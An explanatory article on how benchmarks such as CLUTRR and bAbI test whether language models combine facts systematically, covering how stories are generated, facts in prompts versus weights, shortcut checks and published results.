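# Testing whether transformers combine facts systematically: CLUTRR, bAbI and the choice between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

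## What the tests ask and where a model can find the facts

Relational reasoning means combining known relations between things to reach one that nobody has stated. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. Researchers put such questions to language models, the programs that produce the text in chatbots, to find out whether a model combines facts or only repeats what it met in training. The example family comes from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) made of short family stories. CLUTRR and bAbI, an older collection of short simulated narratives, are the best-known tests that place every needed fact in the prompt, the text a model receives. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) left the facts out of the prompt,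 so a model had to use what it had learned in training, which can be a rather different task even when the question is the same.

### Facts, rules and hops

A fact is one stated relation between two things. Researchers usually write it as a triple of entity, relation and entity, such as (Alice, mother of, Bob) or (Jim, father of, Alice). An entity can be anything with a name, such as a person, a city or a song.

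A rule is a general pattern for deriving a new fact from given ones. For example, if X is the father of Z, and Z is the mother of Y, then X is the grandfather of Y. The rule applies to any people, so if Jim is Alice's father and Alice is Bob's mother, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. Some rules need only one fact. Kassner and colleagues include symmetry among their rules, which lets a model derive "Michelle married Barack" from "Barack married Michelle".

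A hop is one fact used on the way to an answer, and the chain length, k, is the number of facts that a solver must combine. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measures the depth of a question in the same way. The grandfather question has two hops, even if the prompt also contains thirty facts about other families. If we add the fact that Bob is Carol's brother and ask for Carol's grandfather, k rises to three, assuming that Bob and Carol have the same parents.

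Alice is the bridge entity, the item that links two facts. The question "Who is Bob's grandfather?" doesn't mention her, but Bob is connected to the answer, Jim, only through her. In one example, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) has the model complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

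If each relation is a function, so that mother(Bob) = Alice and father(Alice) = Jim, then father(mother(Bob)) = Jim. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) gives the general form. A chain starts at an entity e₀, each step applies a relation, eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), and after k steps it reaches the answer eₖ. The entities between the two ends, e₁ to eₖ₋₁, are bridge entities. For Carol, the chain is father(mother(brother(Carol))), with Bob and Alice as bridges. A function has one value for each input, which is why Yang and colleagues keep to cases with a single or clearly best-known answer. "Bob's mother" qualifies, but "Bob's cousin" might not, because Bob could have several cousins.

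Tests phrase such questions in different ways, which slightly changes what the solver must know. CLUTRR names two people and asks how they are related, so the solver must produce the word "grandfather". "Who is the father of Bob's mother?" asks for a person and states which relations to follow, so the solver doesn't need to know what a grandfather is. "Who is Bob's grandfather?" also asks for a person, but the solver must know that a grandfather is a parent's father.

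### Systematic generalisation

A model could answer many of these questions correctly by learning whole story patterns, so benchmark designers test systematic generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) gives the example that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". In the family stories, the parts are rules. Suppose some training stories cover a mother's father and others cover a brother's relatives, but none requires both, as Carol's question does. CLUTRR holds out combinations of rules in this way, but every individual rule appears in training.

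The notion of systematicity comes from a 1988 argument about human minds. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, by Fodor and Pylyshyn, observes that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". A tourist who memorises one sentence from a phrase book, by contrast, may have no idea how to say the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that a mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, arranged differently, so whoever can think one can think the other. They argue that inference works the same way. Anyone who can infer that John went to the store from a sentence that lists him among two or four shoppers can also do so when the sentence lists three. Nothing in the design of the neural networks of the day ruled out gaps in these abilities, so they concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind, except perhaps in the sense that a network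 could implement a symbol-manipulating system.

Benchmarks can test less of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 systematicity challenge than the shared vocabulary suggests. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, point out that the challenge was to explain why speakers are systematic, not to show that a network can behave systematically. They imagine a language with exactly four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table listing all four would behave perfectly without explaining why every speaker should have all four rather than three. A benchmark records only behaviour, so even a perfect CLUTRR score would leave the challenge largely unanswered. A poor score on held-out combinations is more informative because it counts directly against the claim that the network has learned the rules.

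SCAN brought the idea into tests of modern networks. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The best network got 99.8% of unseen commands right when the data were split at random, but only 1.2% when training showed "jump" just by itself and the test used it in longer commands. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a training method meant to produce human-like recombination in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the resulting model and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training range and sometimes behaved unsystematically inside it.

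### What a transformer does with a prompt

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's list with information from other tokens (in chatbots, only earlier ones), giving the most weight to the most relevant ones. A feed-forward block then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next.

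The weights are the numbers that determine which positions fit each other and what each feed-forward block contributes. Training adjusts them over an enormous amount of text to improve the model's predictions. After that they stay fixed, even when the model answers a question. A model can therefore get a fact from its weights or from the prompt. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) sets out this distinction. The weights contain no list of facts that anyone could read off. If the training text stated often enough that Alice is Bob's mother, then "Bob's mother is" makes "Alice" a likely next word, and saying that the model knows the fact means little more than that.

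Attention can reach only the tokens that are present. When both family facts are in the prompt, a model can make the two hops by attending twice. One layer attends from Bob to the sentence about his mother and retrieves Alice, and a later layer attends from Alice to the sentence about her father and retrieves Jim. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes such a sequence in a fully reverse-engineered three-layer transformer. Early in training, this network only guessed evenly among the candidates. The pretrained model Llama2-7B appears to have done the same until a few steps of extra training taught it to do the look-ups properly.

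Chan and colleagues found that transformers generalise differently from information in their weights than from information in the prompt. They trained small transformers to label items with two features. The models saw AX, AW and BW, whose labels depended only on the first letter, and then had to label BX. The rule gives BX the same label as BW, but similarity alone doesn't settle the label, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. Models that had learned the examples in their weights followed the rule, and models that had the examples only in the prompt split evenly between the two labels. A language model with 70 billion parameters did lean towards the rule when working from the prompt, and smaller ones leaned less. In these labelling puzzles, which are quite different from family-tree problems, models followed the rule better from the weights, whereas models tend to combine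 facts better when the facts are in the prompt.

### Four conditions

An open-book test puts every fact needed for the answer in the prompt. A closed-book test leaves the facts out, so the model must use facts stored in its weights during training. The tester also decides whether the model may write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) or must answer at once (answer-only). Combining facts without written steps is called latent reasoning. The two choices give four conditions, and the same family question can be asked in all of them.

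| | Reasoning written out | Answer-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts in the prompt** | "Alice is Bob's mother. Jim is Alice's father. Who is Bob's grandfather? Think step by step." | "Alice is Bob's mother. Jim is Alice's father. Who is Bob's grandfather? Give only the name." |
| **Facts in the weights** | "Who is Bob's grandfather? Think step by step." | "Who is Bob's grandfather? Give only the name." |

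The closed-book prompts make sense only if both facts were in the training data, perhaps in two otherwise unrelated documents. No prompt in the table states the rule that a mother's father is a grandfather, so the model must always get it from its weights, even when an open-book prompt supplies the facts.

When the facts are in the prompt and the model writes out its reasoning, it has to find the sentence about Bob's mother, write down "Alice", find the sentence about Alice's father, and apply the rule. Because every step is a look-up in visible text, errors point to trouble with reading, picking the right facts from many, or applying the rule.

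Without written steps, the model must do both look-ups before it produces its first word. Results in this condition differ sharply. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on prompts of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements that two people were born in the same year, and a question. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Yet the far larger DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly, with sixteen decoy chains in the prompt. Size is the obvious explanation, but the tests' wording and the models' training also differ, so size may not account for the whole gap.

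When the facts are in the weights and the model can write out intermediate steps, it must first recall that Bob's mother is Alice. Once it has written "Alice", it can attend to the name, and only a one-hop question about Alice's father remains. In effect, the model adds the facts it needs to its own prompt, and the hard part is recalling them.

In the closed-book, answer-only condition, the model must recall two facts and combine them in a single pass through the layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) explains why the order in which the facts are stored could matter. Earlier work suggests that a transformer stores a given fact mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact that Alice's father is Jim sits in layer 10 and the fact that Bob's mother is Alice sits in layer 20. By the time the model has retrieved Alice, it has already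 passed the layer where it could have looked up Jim. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so storage order alone cannot explain why a model fails nearly always. The problem does not arise when the facts are in the prompt, because attention can reach both at once.

A model can also combine written and latent reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* notes that a model doing two hops inside each written step could in principle reason twice as deep with a chain of thought of the same length.

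Each condition needs precautions before its score is meaningful. In the small open-book prompt above, a model can choose Jim by elimination, because Bob is in the question and Alice is a woman. This is a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require, and decoy chains are added to prevent it. If the prompt is about real people, the model may already know the facts from training. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) observes that open-book accuracy cannot show whether a correct answer came from the supplied text or from the weights. Invented names remove this doubt because the weights hold no facts about the people in the prompt.

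Closed-book tests need to check that the facts are in the model's weights. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests a family of small models on the same questions with and without a passage containing the answer, and every model did much better with the passage. A gain like that may reflect missing knowledge rather than anything about reasoning. Detkov and colleagues therefore first ask the model for each fact separately, and drop any chain that contains a fact it gets wrong.

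A search tool turns a closed-book question into an open-book one if the search finds the facts and the model uses them, because whatever the tool retrieves joins the prompt. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents, models that look things up on the web, on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions. With all tools removed, one model answered 44.5% of them from memory within four attempts. When the researchers gave it back a search tool but deleted the documents that supported the right answers, its score fell to 8.0%. An agent's score can thus mix open-book and closed-book work, and you can't tell from the score alone how much of each it includes.

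Even with the precautions in place, the same model can score very differently from one condition to another. Detkov and colleagues asked models two-hop questions about real-world facts and had them give only the answer. The three models that got every question right with the facts in the prompt got between 37% and 64% right from memory, although each had answered correctly when asked for each fact on its own. A score from one of the four conditions therefore may not show how a model would do in the other three.

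## How CLUTRR builds a story that contains every needed fact

CLUTRR builds each story backwards from its answer. A program picks the answer, works out a set of facts that imply it, and then turns those facts into prose, so the story contains everything a reader needs to answer the question except the rules of kinship. A researcher can also choose in advance how many facts the reader must combine, for example exactly six, which is hard to do with text that people wrote for another purpose.

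The puzzle comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of AI in which programs infer general rules from examples. Family relations are a classic exercise in the field. According to *Introducing CLUTRR*, a page that explains the benchmark to newcomers, the older programs received some of the rules as background knowledge. CLUTRR supplies no rules, so a model has to learn from the training stories alone both how English sentences express family ties and how those ties combine.

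### The rules and the family

The generator that Sinha and colleagues published starts from a list of 16 rules, each of which derives a new fact from two others. A child's child is a grandchild, a sibling's child is a nephew or niece, and a spouse's parent is a parent-in-law. In some rules, the derived relation is the same as one of the original two. For example, a child's sibling is also one's child. The rules don't include gender, so once the program has derived "grandchild", it looks up the person's gender to choose between "grandson" and "granddaughter".

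Eleven relations with two words each give 22 possible answers. The rules can produce only nine of these relations, because no rule combines two facts into a marriage or a brother- or sister-in-law. That leaves 18 words, so a random guess among them would be right about one time in 18. Sinha and colleagues kept the list of rules short to avoid facts that allow two answers, but some labels are still ambiguous.

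Next the program makes up a family. *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning* (Sinha, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure for a prototype. The program creates one person, adds a partner of the opposite sex, gives the couple a random number of children, and does the same for each child until it reaches a set number of generations. In the 2019 version the user can also set how likely people are to marry. At first the family contains only marriages and parent–child links. The program then applies the 16 rules repeatedly until it has added the grandparent, uncle and in-law relations. The result is a graph, with people as points and relations as the lines between them.

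### From an answer to a set of facts

From this graph the program draws one relation at random, which becomes the answer. Suppose it draws (Jim, grandson of, Brett).

The program then applies the rules in reverse, from a conclusion to facts that would prove it, a method called backward chaining. Since a child's child is a grandchild, it can replace the target with (Boyd, son of, Brett) and (Jim, son of, Boyd). Since a child's sibling is a child, it can replace (Boyd, son of, Brett) with (Frank, son of, Brett) and (Boyd, brother of, Frank). Three facts now imply the target. At each step the program randomly chooses which fact to replace and which rule to use.

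Ordinary backward chaining stops as soon as it has a proof. The graph already contains the target, so the program would stop immediately if it did not run for a fixed number of iterations. Sinha and colleagues describe k iterations that yield k facts. Each replacement adds one fact, so this count is correct if drawing the target counts as the first iteration.

The chosen facts form a path through the family, here from Brett to Frank to Boyd to Jim, with Frank and Boyd as bridge entities. A chain of k facts links k + 1 people. A link can be a more distant relation, because the graph also contains the derived relations. In one sample story, for example, one link is that Christopher is Randolph's nephew, which the rules derive from two other relations.

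### From facts to prose

Sinha and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the stories because they found filling in a template for each fact, such as "B is the wife of A", too artificial. Each worker received a set of facts and wrote a short story that mentioned all of them without revealing the relation they implied. In the sample instructions, the facts that John is Sylvia's father and Patrick is her brother become a story about a proud father and a "love-hate relationship" between siblings. Workers were paid 50 cents per story, and other workers reviewed the results.

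The team collected 6,016 paraphrases, of which 1,868 cover one fact, 1,890 cover two and 2,258 cover three. The benchmark includes only the 79% whose quality reviewers agreed on. The wording varies widely, and two paraphrases of the same facts share on average only about a fifth of the distinct words they use between them.

The collected paraphrases cover at most three facts because the number of relation patterns grows rapidly with length. A relation pattern is the sequence of relations along a chain, such as son, brother, son. In the 2018 prototype, Sinha and colleagues counted the patterns in families of three generations with three children per couple. Ignoring gender, they found 20 patterns of length three, 305 of length five and 2,814 of length seven. The 2019 team collected an average of 19 paraphrases for each pattern of up to three facts, which would have been impractical for the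 longer patterns. The generator therefore replaces the names in short paraphrases with blanks and joins the paraphrases into longer stories.

In one such story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank phones his brother Boyd because he wants to go out for some beers. Boyd goes to the baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Brett and Jim are related. The first two sentences come from a single paraphrase covering two facts, which appears elsewhere in the benchmark as a complete story about Brett and Boyd. The third comes from another paraphrase, which a different sample story uses for Arthur and his son Randolph.

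To solve it, a reader first extracts the facts (Brett, father of, Frank), (Boyd, brother of, Frank) and (Jim, son of, Boyd), which requires working out the pronouns and ignoring the beers. To follow the path from Brett to Jim, the reader has to reverse the first fact. Since Brett is Frank's father, Frank is Brett's son. Boyd is Frank's brother, so he is also Brett's son. Jim is Boyd's son, so he is Brett's grandson.

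The order of these steps matters. A reader who starts from the other end will correctly work out that Jim is Frank's nephew, but will then need a rule for a son's nephew, which the list doesn't have. A model that only combined facts from left to right would solve the Brett story but get stuck on others. In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) handle this by treating the kinship rules as a grammar. Their program searches for an order in which the rules reduce the whole sequence of relations to a single one, much as a parser reduces a string of words to a sentence.

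The program supplies every needed fact, but a worker's paraphrase can introduce errors. In *LLMs can sanitize annotations!*, Sinha traces one faulty story that a user reported. In it, Kathleen meets her father, Henry, for lunch, Howard looks at cars with his son Wayne, and Howard likes spending time with his aunt Kathleen. The benchmark's answer is that Henry is Wayne's father, but the text makes him Wayne's great-grandfather, which isn't among the 22 choices. In the facts the program generated, Howard was Wayne's son, and the worker who wrote the sentence about the cars seems to have swapped the two men. With the names corrected, Kathleen is the aunt of Wayne's son and therefore Wayne's sister, so Henry is the father of both.

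Sinha checked by hand 127 one-fact paraphrases that a language model had misread and found mistakes in 23% of them. Three quarters of these were swaps of this kind. Version 1.3 of the generator repairs or drops the bad paraphrases he found. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, generated 400 stories with that version and still traced 16 wrong answers to the data. In one of these stories, Bruno is Maryann's uncle according to the official answer but her son according to a sentence added as noise.

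### Why the question is only a pair of names

CLUTRR gives the model two names instead of an English question, and the model has to pick one of the 22 relation words. Earlier researchers had found that the wording of a question can reveal something about its answer, whereas a bare pair of names reveals nothing about the relation. The answer states what the second person is to the first. In an example from *Dataset Card for CLUTRR*, which documents the released files, Lillian and her daughter April visit Lillian's mother, Ashley. The pair is (April, Ashley), and the answer is "grandmother". If Jim is Brett's grandson, the answer is "grandson" for (Brett, Jim) and "grandfather" for (Jim, Brett).

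The generator draws characters' names from a list of 300 common English first names. In the 2019 experiments, the team replaced each name with a numbered tag and shuffled the numbers for every story. If the first person mentioned had always been number one, a model could have learned to rely on positions in the text. The tags also remove the gender information that a name like "Jim" gives, so the model has to use words like "his son" to tell whether the answer should be "grandson" or "granddaughter".

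Every story also has new people in it, so nothing a model learns about the Frank in one story helps with the Frank in the next. Many earlier tests of reasoning over networks of facts used the same people or things in training and testing, so a model could learn about them in advance. Using invented names in an open-book prompt is the same precaution.

### What training leaves out

Even with new people, a model could succeed by memorising phrases or whole relation patterns, so the benchmark keeps some material out of training, including some of the wording. The 2019 team set aside 20% of the paraphrases and wrote the test stories using only those, so a model has to handle sentences it has never seen.

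CLUTRR also sets aside 10% of the relation patterns with three or more facts. These patterns provide most of the test for systematic generalisation. For example, the pattern son, brother, son might first appear in the test.

CLUTRR's training data includes every two-fact pattern. A model that has never seen that a sibling's child is a nephew or niece cannot derive it from the other rules, because it depends on what the English words mean. Testing a model on a missing pair would therefore measure guessing. Once a model knows every pair, it has the parts for any longer chain, so a failure on a new pattern counts as a failure to combine them.

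Finally, the test includes chains longer than any in training. In the 2018 prototype, Sinha and colleagues trained a recurrent network only on three-fact stories. It scored 100% on three-fact test stories, 46.6% on four-fact stories and zero on stories of five or six facts. A test that stopped at three facts would have missed this failure. A score of zero is worse than guessing, so what the network had learned was misleading on longer chains.

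The generator has separate options for restricting wording and patterns. Both are off by default, and the generator's instructions, *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoniong*, call that setting easy because of a data leak. New wording with familiar patterns counts as medium difficulty. Familiar wording with new patterns may still be easy, since a language model might exploit the syntax. The hardest setting changes both. A CLUTRR score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author reports the setting used.

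### Facts that the answer doesn't need

So far, every sentence in a story has either stated a needed fact or added harmless detail. The generator can also add noise facts, which are true statements about family relations that the answer doesn't depend on. The three types of noise fact are easiest to tell apart on the path from Brett to Jim.

A supporting fact belongs to a side path that leaves the main path and rejoins it. For example, we could add that Frank's mother is Sue and that Boyd is Sue's son. Two routes then connect Brett and Jim, the original one and a longer one through Sue, and both lead to "grandson". An irrelevant fact belongs to a side path that starts at one end of the main path and does not rejoin it, for example that Jim has a sister, Ann. Disconnected facts concern people with no link to the rest of the story, such as Teri and her daughter.

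The documentation for the released files numbers these types inconsistently. The dataset card's explanation lists type 2 as irrelevant and type 3 as supporting, but the generator's instructions and the card's own split names reverse the two numbers.

### The 2019 experiment

Sinha and colleagues trained each model on 5,000 stories per chain length. One set-up used chains of two and three facts, and another used chains of two, three and four. They tested on 100 stories for each length from two to ten, and repeated everything ten times with newly generated stories.

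Most of the models took the text as input. They included LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), RN and MAC (two existing networks designed for relational reasoning), and BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on a large amount of ordinary text. For comparison, a graph attention network received the family graph directly, as points and labelled lines, instead of the text.

The graph network was nearly perfect on the held-out patterns of three facts. The best text model on those patterns, BERT-LSTM, feeds BERT's output into a small trainable LSTM and scored far lower. Every model got worse as chains grew beyond the training lengths. Training on four-fact stories as well helped every model, especially the graph network.

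The noise experiments used only stories of two and three facts. The table gives average accuracy over the ten runs for five of the seven models, where 1.00 means every answer was right.

| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM with attention | MAC | BERT | BERT-LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Clean | Supporting | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
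| Clean | Irrelevant | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Clean | Disconnected | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Supporting | Supporting | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Disconnected | Disconnected | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

On clean stories the graph network got everything right, BERT-LSTM got two thirds and BERT alone got 37%. BERT's low score is weak evidence about transformers because the team froze its weights and trained only a small classifier on top, so BERT learned nothing from the family stories. The models also had to name the relation immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

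After training on clean stories, the graph network's score fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.24 when the test stories contained supporting facts, even though these facts are true and should do no harm by adding a second route to the same answer. Sinha and colleagues attribute the drop to loops, which form when a side path rejoins the main path and which the clean training stories did not contain. After training on stories with loops, the network scored 0.98. The network trained on clean stories had therefore learned a procedure that gave the right answer on simple paths, rather than the rules themselves. The paper also describes the network as unaffected by disconnected facts, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.80 on stories containing them, with a wide spread between runs.

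Several text models did better when the test stories contained noise. The LSTM with attention rose from 0.58 to 0.76 when the stories had supporting facts. Sinha and colleagues think this is probably because extra sentences about the same people give extra clues, such as their gender. If so, some of the errors on clean stories were mistakes like "grandson" for "granddaughter", which had little to do with combining facts. Training on noisy stories did not reliably help the text models.

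The text models may have done so much worse than the graph network because they failed to read the stories or because they failed to combine what they read. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues ran a control in which they cut the pool of paraphrases to a fifth and used the same paraphrases in training and testing, while still holding out relation patterns. The text models then came close to the graph network in both training settings. They could apparently handle new patterns when the sentences were familiar, and the team concluded that the main problem was reading unfamiliar prose.

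This is open to doubt, because familiar sentences also make shortcuts easier. The paper's appendix suggests that models "exploit the underlying language layer" when the wording repeats. But a model that recognises a sentence still has to combine three relations into a pattern it hasn't met, so recognition alone shouldn't be enough. A second experiment also suggests that reading the text is a source of difficulty. When the team replaced the paraphrases with plain one-line sentences, in the style of the older bAbI tests, MAC's average over a range of noise conditions rose from 0.53 to 0.84, while the graph network's stayed at 0.82. BERT also improved, but only to 0.58.

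Faulty paraphrases probably widened the gap too. If a worker swapped a father and a son, the text models read the error, while the graph network still received the program's original facts. Some gap between graphs and text has persisted. Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) presents a network that solves every story of five to ten facts from the graph, whereas the best published result he found from the text is 73.2%, by a reasoning model.

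### How people did

Sinha and colleagues also gave clean stories to people. Crowd workers answered 85% of two-fact stories and 77% of three-fact stories correctly, but only 48% at four facts, 42% at five and 41% at six. Trained annotators with unlimited time answered every story correctly.

The "time-limited" crowd workers had up to 30 minutes per puzzle but took 1 minute 23 seconds on average, so the limit put little pressure on them. The trained annotators had pen and paper and averaged 6 minutes. Because the groups differed in training, time and tools, we can't tell which of these explains the difference in their scores. The trained annotators' perfect score does establish that the text contained enough to get the answer, at least for the clean stories of up to six facts that they saw.

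The annotators could also use pen and paper to write down intermediate steps, which the networks could not do. In that respect, the crowd workers, who took little more than a minute per story, may be the closer comparison. The best text model was not so far behind them on short stories. Both groups rated longer stories as harder, from about 1.5 out of 5 for two facts to about 4.5 for six. Sinha and colleagues did not test people on stories with noise facts, leaving that for a later study.

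## bAbI and other tests that put every fact in the prompt

Some CLUTRR stories contain errors because the people who wrote them swapped a father and a son. bAbI avoids this problem because a program writes every sentence and answer. Weston, Bordes and colleagues presented it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) as 20 separate tasks, each testing a single skill in the simplest way they could find. They expected a model that failed a task to fail real tasks that need the same skill, but they didn't claim that passing all 20 would amount to understanding language.

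### A small simulated world

The program simulates a world like that of a text adventure game, typically with four people, six places and three objects. People walk around, pick things up, put them down and hand them to each other. Constraints keep the events coherent, so nobody can pick up an object that someone else is holding. The program records each event as a command, such as "joe get football", and a simple grammar turns the command into English. The verbs vary ("get" can become "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took"), but the vocabulary is only about 150 words. Since the program tracks where everything is, it can compute the answer to every question it generates.

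A supporting fact is a sentence that the answer depends on. If Mary has travelled to the office, "Where is Mary?" has one supporting fact. In the two-fact example, John is in the playground, John picks up the football, and Bob goes to the kitchen. The question is "Where is the football?", and no sentence gives the football's location. The solver has to combine (John, holds, football) with (John, is in, playground) through the bridge entity, John, using the rule that a carried object is wherever its carrier is. The answer is "playground". The sentence about Bob is a distractor, and a model that always chose the last place in the story would answer "kitchen".

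In the three-fact example, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The answer to "Where was the apple before the kitchen?" depends on the first three events and their order. Order matters here, unlike in CLUTRR, because John's location changes when he moves, while Jim remains Brett's grandson throughout a family story.

Tasks that need more supporting facts also have longer stories. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 6 sentences per story in the one-fact task, about 16 in the two-fact task and 52 in the three-fact task. If a model does worse on three facts than on one, the reason could be the extra hops or the longer story.

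bAbI states almost none of the rules, so a model must learn from examples that going to the office means leaving the kitchen. Task 15 is an exception. Its stories contain general statements, such as that sheep are afraid of wolves, and the model has to apply one of them to a sheep called Gertrude.

### The first results

Weston and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 questions per task and counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy, a threshold they called arbitrary. The table lists the accuracy (in %) on each of the 20 tasks for the team's best model and for an LSTM, the type of recurrent network later used in the CLUTRR experiments.

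| Task | Sample question and answer | LSTM | Best memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One supporting fact | Where is Mary? Office | 50 | 100 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | Where is the football? Playground | 20 | 100 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | Where was the apple before the kitchen? Office | 20 | 100 |
| 4. Relations between two things | What is north of the bedroom? Office | 61 | 100 |
| 5. Relations between three things | Who gave the cake to Fred? Mary | 70 | 98 |
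| 6. Yes/no questions | Is John in the playground? No | 48 | 100 |
| 7. Counting | How many objects is Daniel holding? Two | 49 | 85 |
| 8. Lists | What is Daniel holding? Milk, football | 45 | 91 |
| 9. Negation | Is Fred in the office? No | 64 | 100 |
| 10. Uncertain statements | Is John in the classroom? Maybe | 44 | 98 |
| 11. Pronouns | Where is Daniel? Studio | 72 | 100 |
| 12. Two people in one sentence | Where is Jeff? Park | 74 | 100 |
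| 13. Pronouns for two people | Where is Daniel? Garden | 94 | 100 |
| 14. Time expressions | Where was Julie before the park? School | 27 | 99 |
| 15. Deduction | What is Gertrude afraid of? Wolves | 21 | 100 |
| 16. Induction | What color is Greg? White | 23 | 100 |
| 17. Relative position | Is the red square to the left of the triangle? Yes | 51 | 65 |
| 18. Relative size | Will the box fit in the suitcase? Yes | 52 | 95 |
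| 19. Finding a path | How do you go from den to kitchen? West, north | 8 | 36 |
| 20. Motives | Why did John go to the kitchen? Hungry | 91 | 100 |

The LSTM passed no task and averaged 49%. A memory network stores each sentence separately. It looks up the sentence that best matches the question, then the sentence that best matches the question and the first sentence together. The original design always made two look-ups and scored 20% on the three-fact task. A version that chose how many look-ups to make scored 100%. The best version averaged 93% and passed 16 tasks. The comparison favors the memory network, though, because its training data marked the supporting facts, whereas the LSTM was trained only on the answers.

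With more training data, the memory network also passed the list task (5,000 examples) and the counting task (10,000). It still failed the relative position and path finding tasks, which Weston and colleagues thought required a general search procedure.

By 2021, models had effectively solved the tasks. Tamari and colleagues trained models on a larger release, with 9,000 questions for each of 12 story tasks. Both the best network built for bAbI and a general pretrained transformer scored above 99%.

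### Deleting part of the input

A model that scores 99% may be using a shortcut. The main check is to delete something the answer should depend on, such as the question, then train and test the model on what is left and see whether the score drops. Researchers call this a partial-input check. If a model does as well without the question, success on that task is no evidence that a model connects the question with the story.

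In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran this check on bAbI with a later kind of memory network. For the passage-only version, they paired each story with a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only version, they scrambled the stories. The table shows accuracy in % on nine of the tasks.

| Task | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
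|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One supporting fact | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2. Two supporting facts | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3. Three supporting facts | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 6. Yes/no questions | 100 | 50 | 48 |
| 7. Counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 13. Pronouns for two people | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 16. Induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 18. Relative size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 20. Motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

These numbers mean little unless they are compared with guessing. Guessing gets half of yes/no questions right, and 18% on the one-fact task is about what picking one of six places at random would give. The passage-only network did far better. It got at least half of the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks, and 86% on the two-fact task, even though its input didn't show which object the question was about.

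The shortcuts probably differ between tasks. If a story ends with Daniel being hungry, a model can guess that he will go to the kitchen without seeing the question. In the size task, a model can learn during training that cupboards are bigger than boxes, and then answer whether the cupboard fits in the box without using the story. That would make the task closed-book.

On the three-fact task, the network scored higher without the real question (60%) than with it (39%). A new model that raised the score from 39% to 60% would look like progress in combining three facts, but it might only be better at guessing from the story. Kaushik and Lipton therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark or a new model also report scores for models given only part of the input.

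A high score on partial input proves that a shortcut exists, but not that a given model uses it. A low score is reassuring but doesn't rule out cues that depend on both the question and the story. Some benchmarks are hard to do well on with partial input. On SQuAD, a set of questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs, the F1 score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. F1 measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

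The same check can show how much of a passage matters. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one. Given only the last of the 20 sentences, Kaushik and Lipton's network did about as well on names and slightly better on prepositions, but worse on common nouns.

### Testing new combinations in Dyna-bAbI

bAbI's test questions also combine skills only in the ways that the training questions do, so they cannot measure systematic generalisation. Tamari and colleagues rebuilt the simulator to fix this. In the original, each task had its own fixed script, whereas in Dyna-bAbI a settings file determines which events, kinds of sentence and questions appear together. For example, training can cover object tracking (task 2) and pronouns (task 11) separately, and a test question can then require both.

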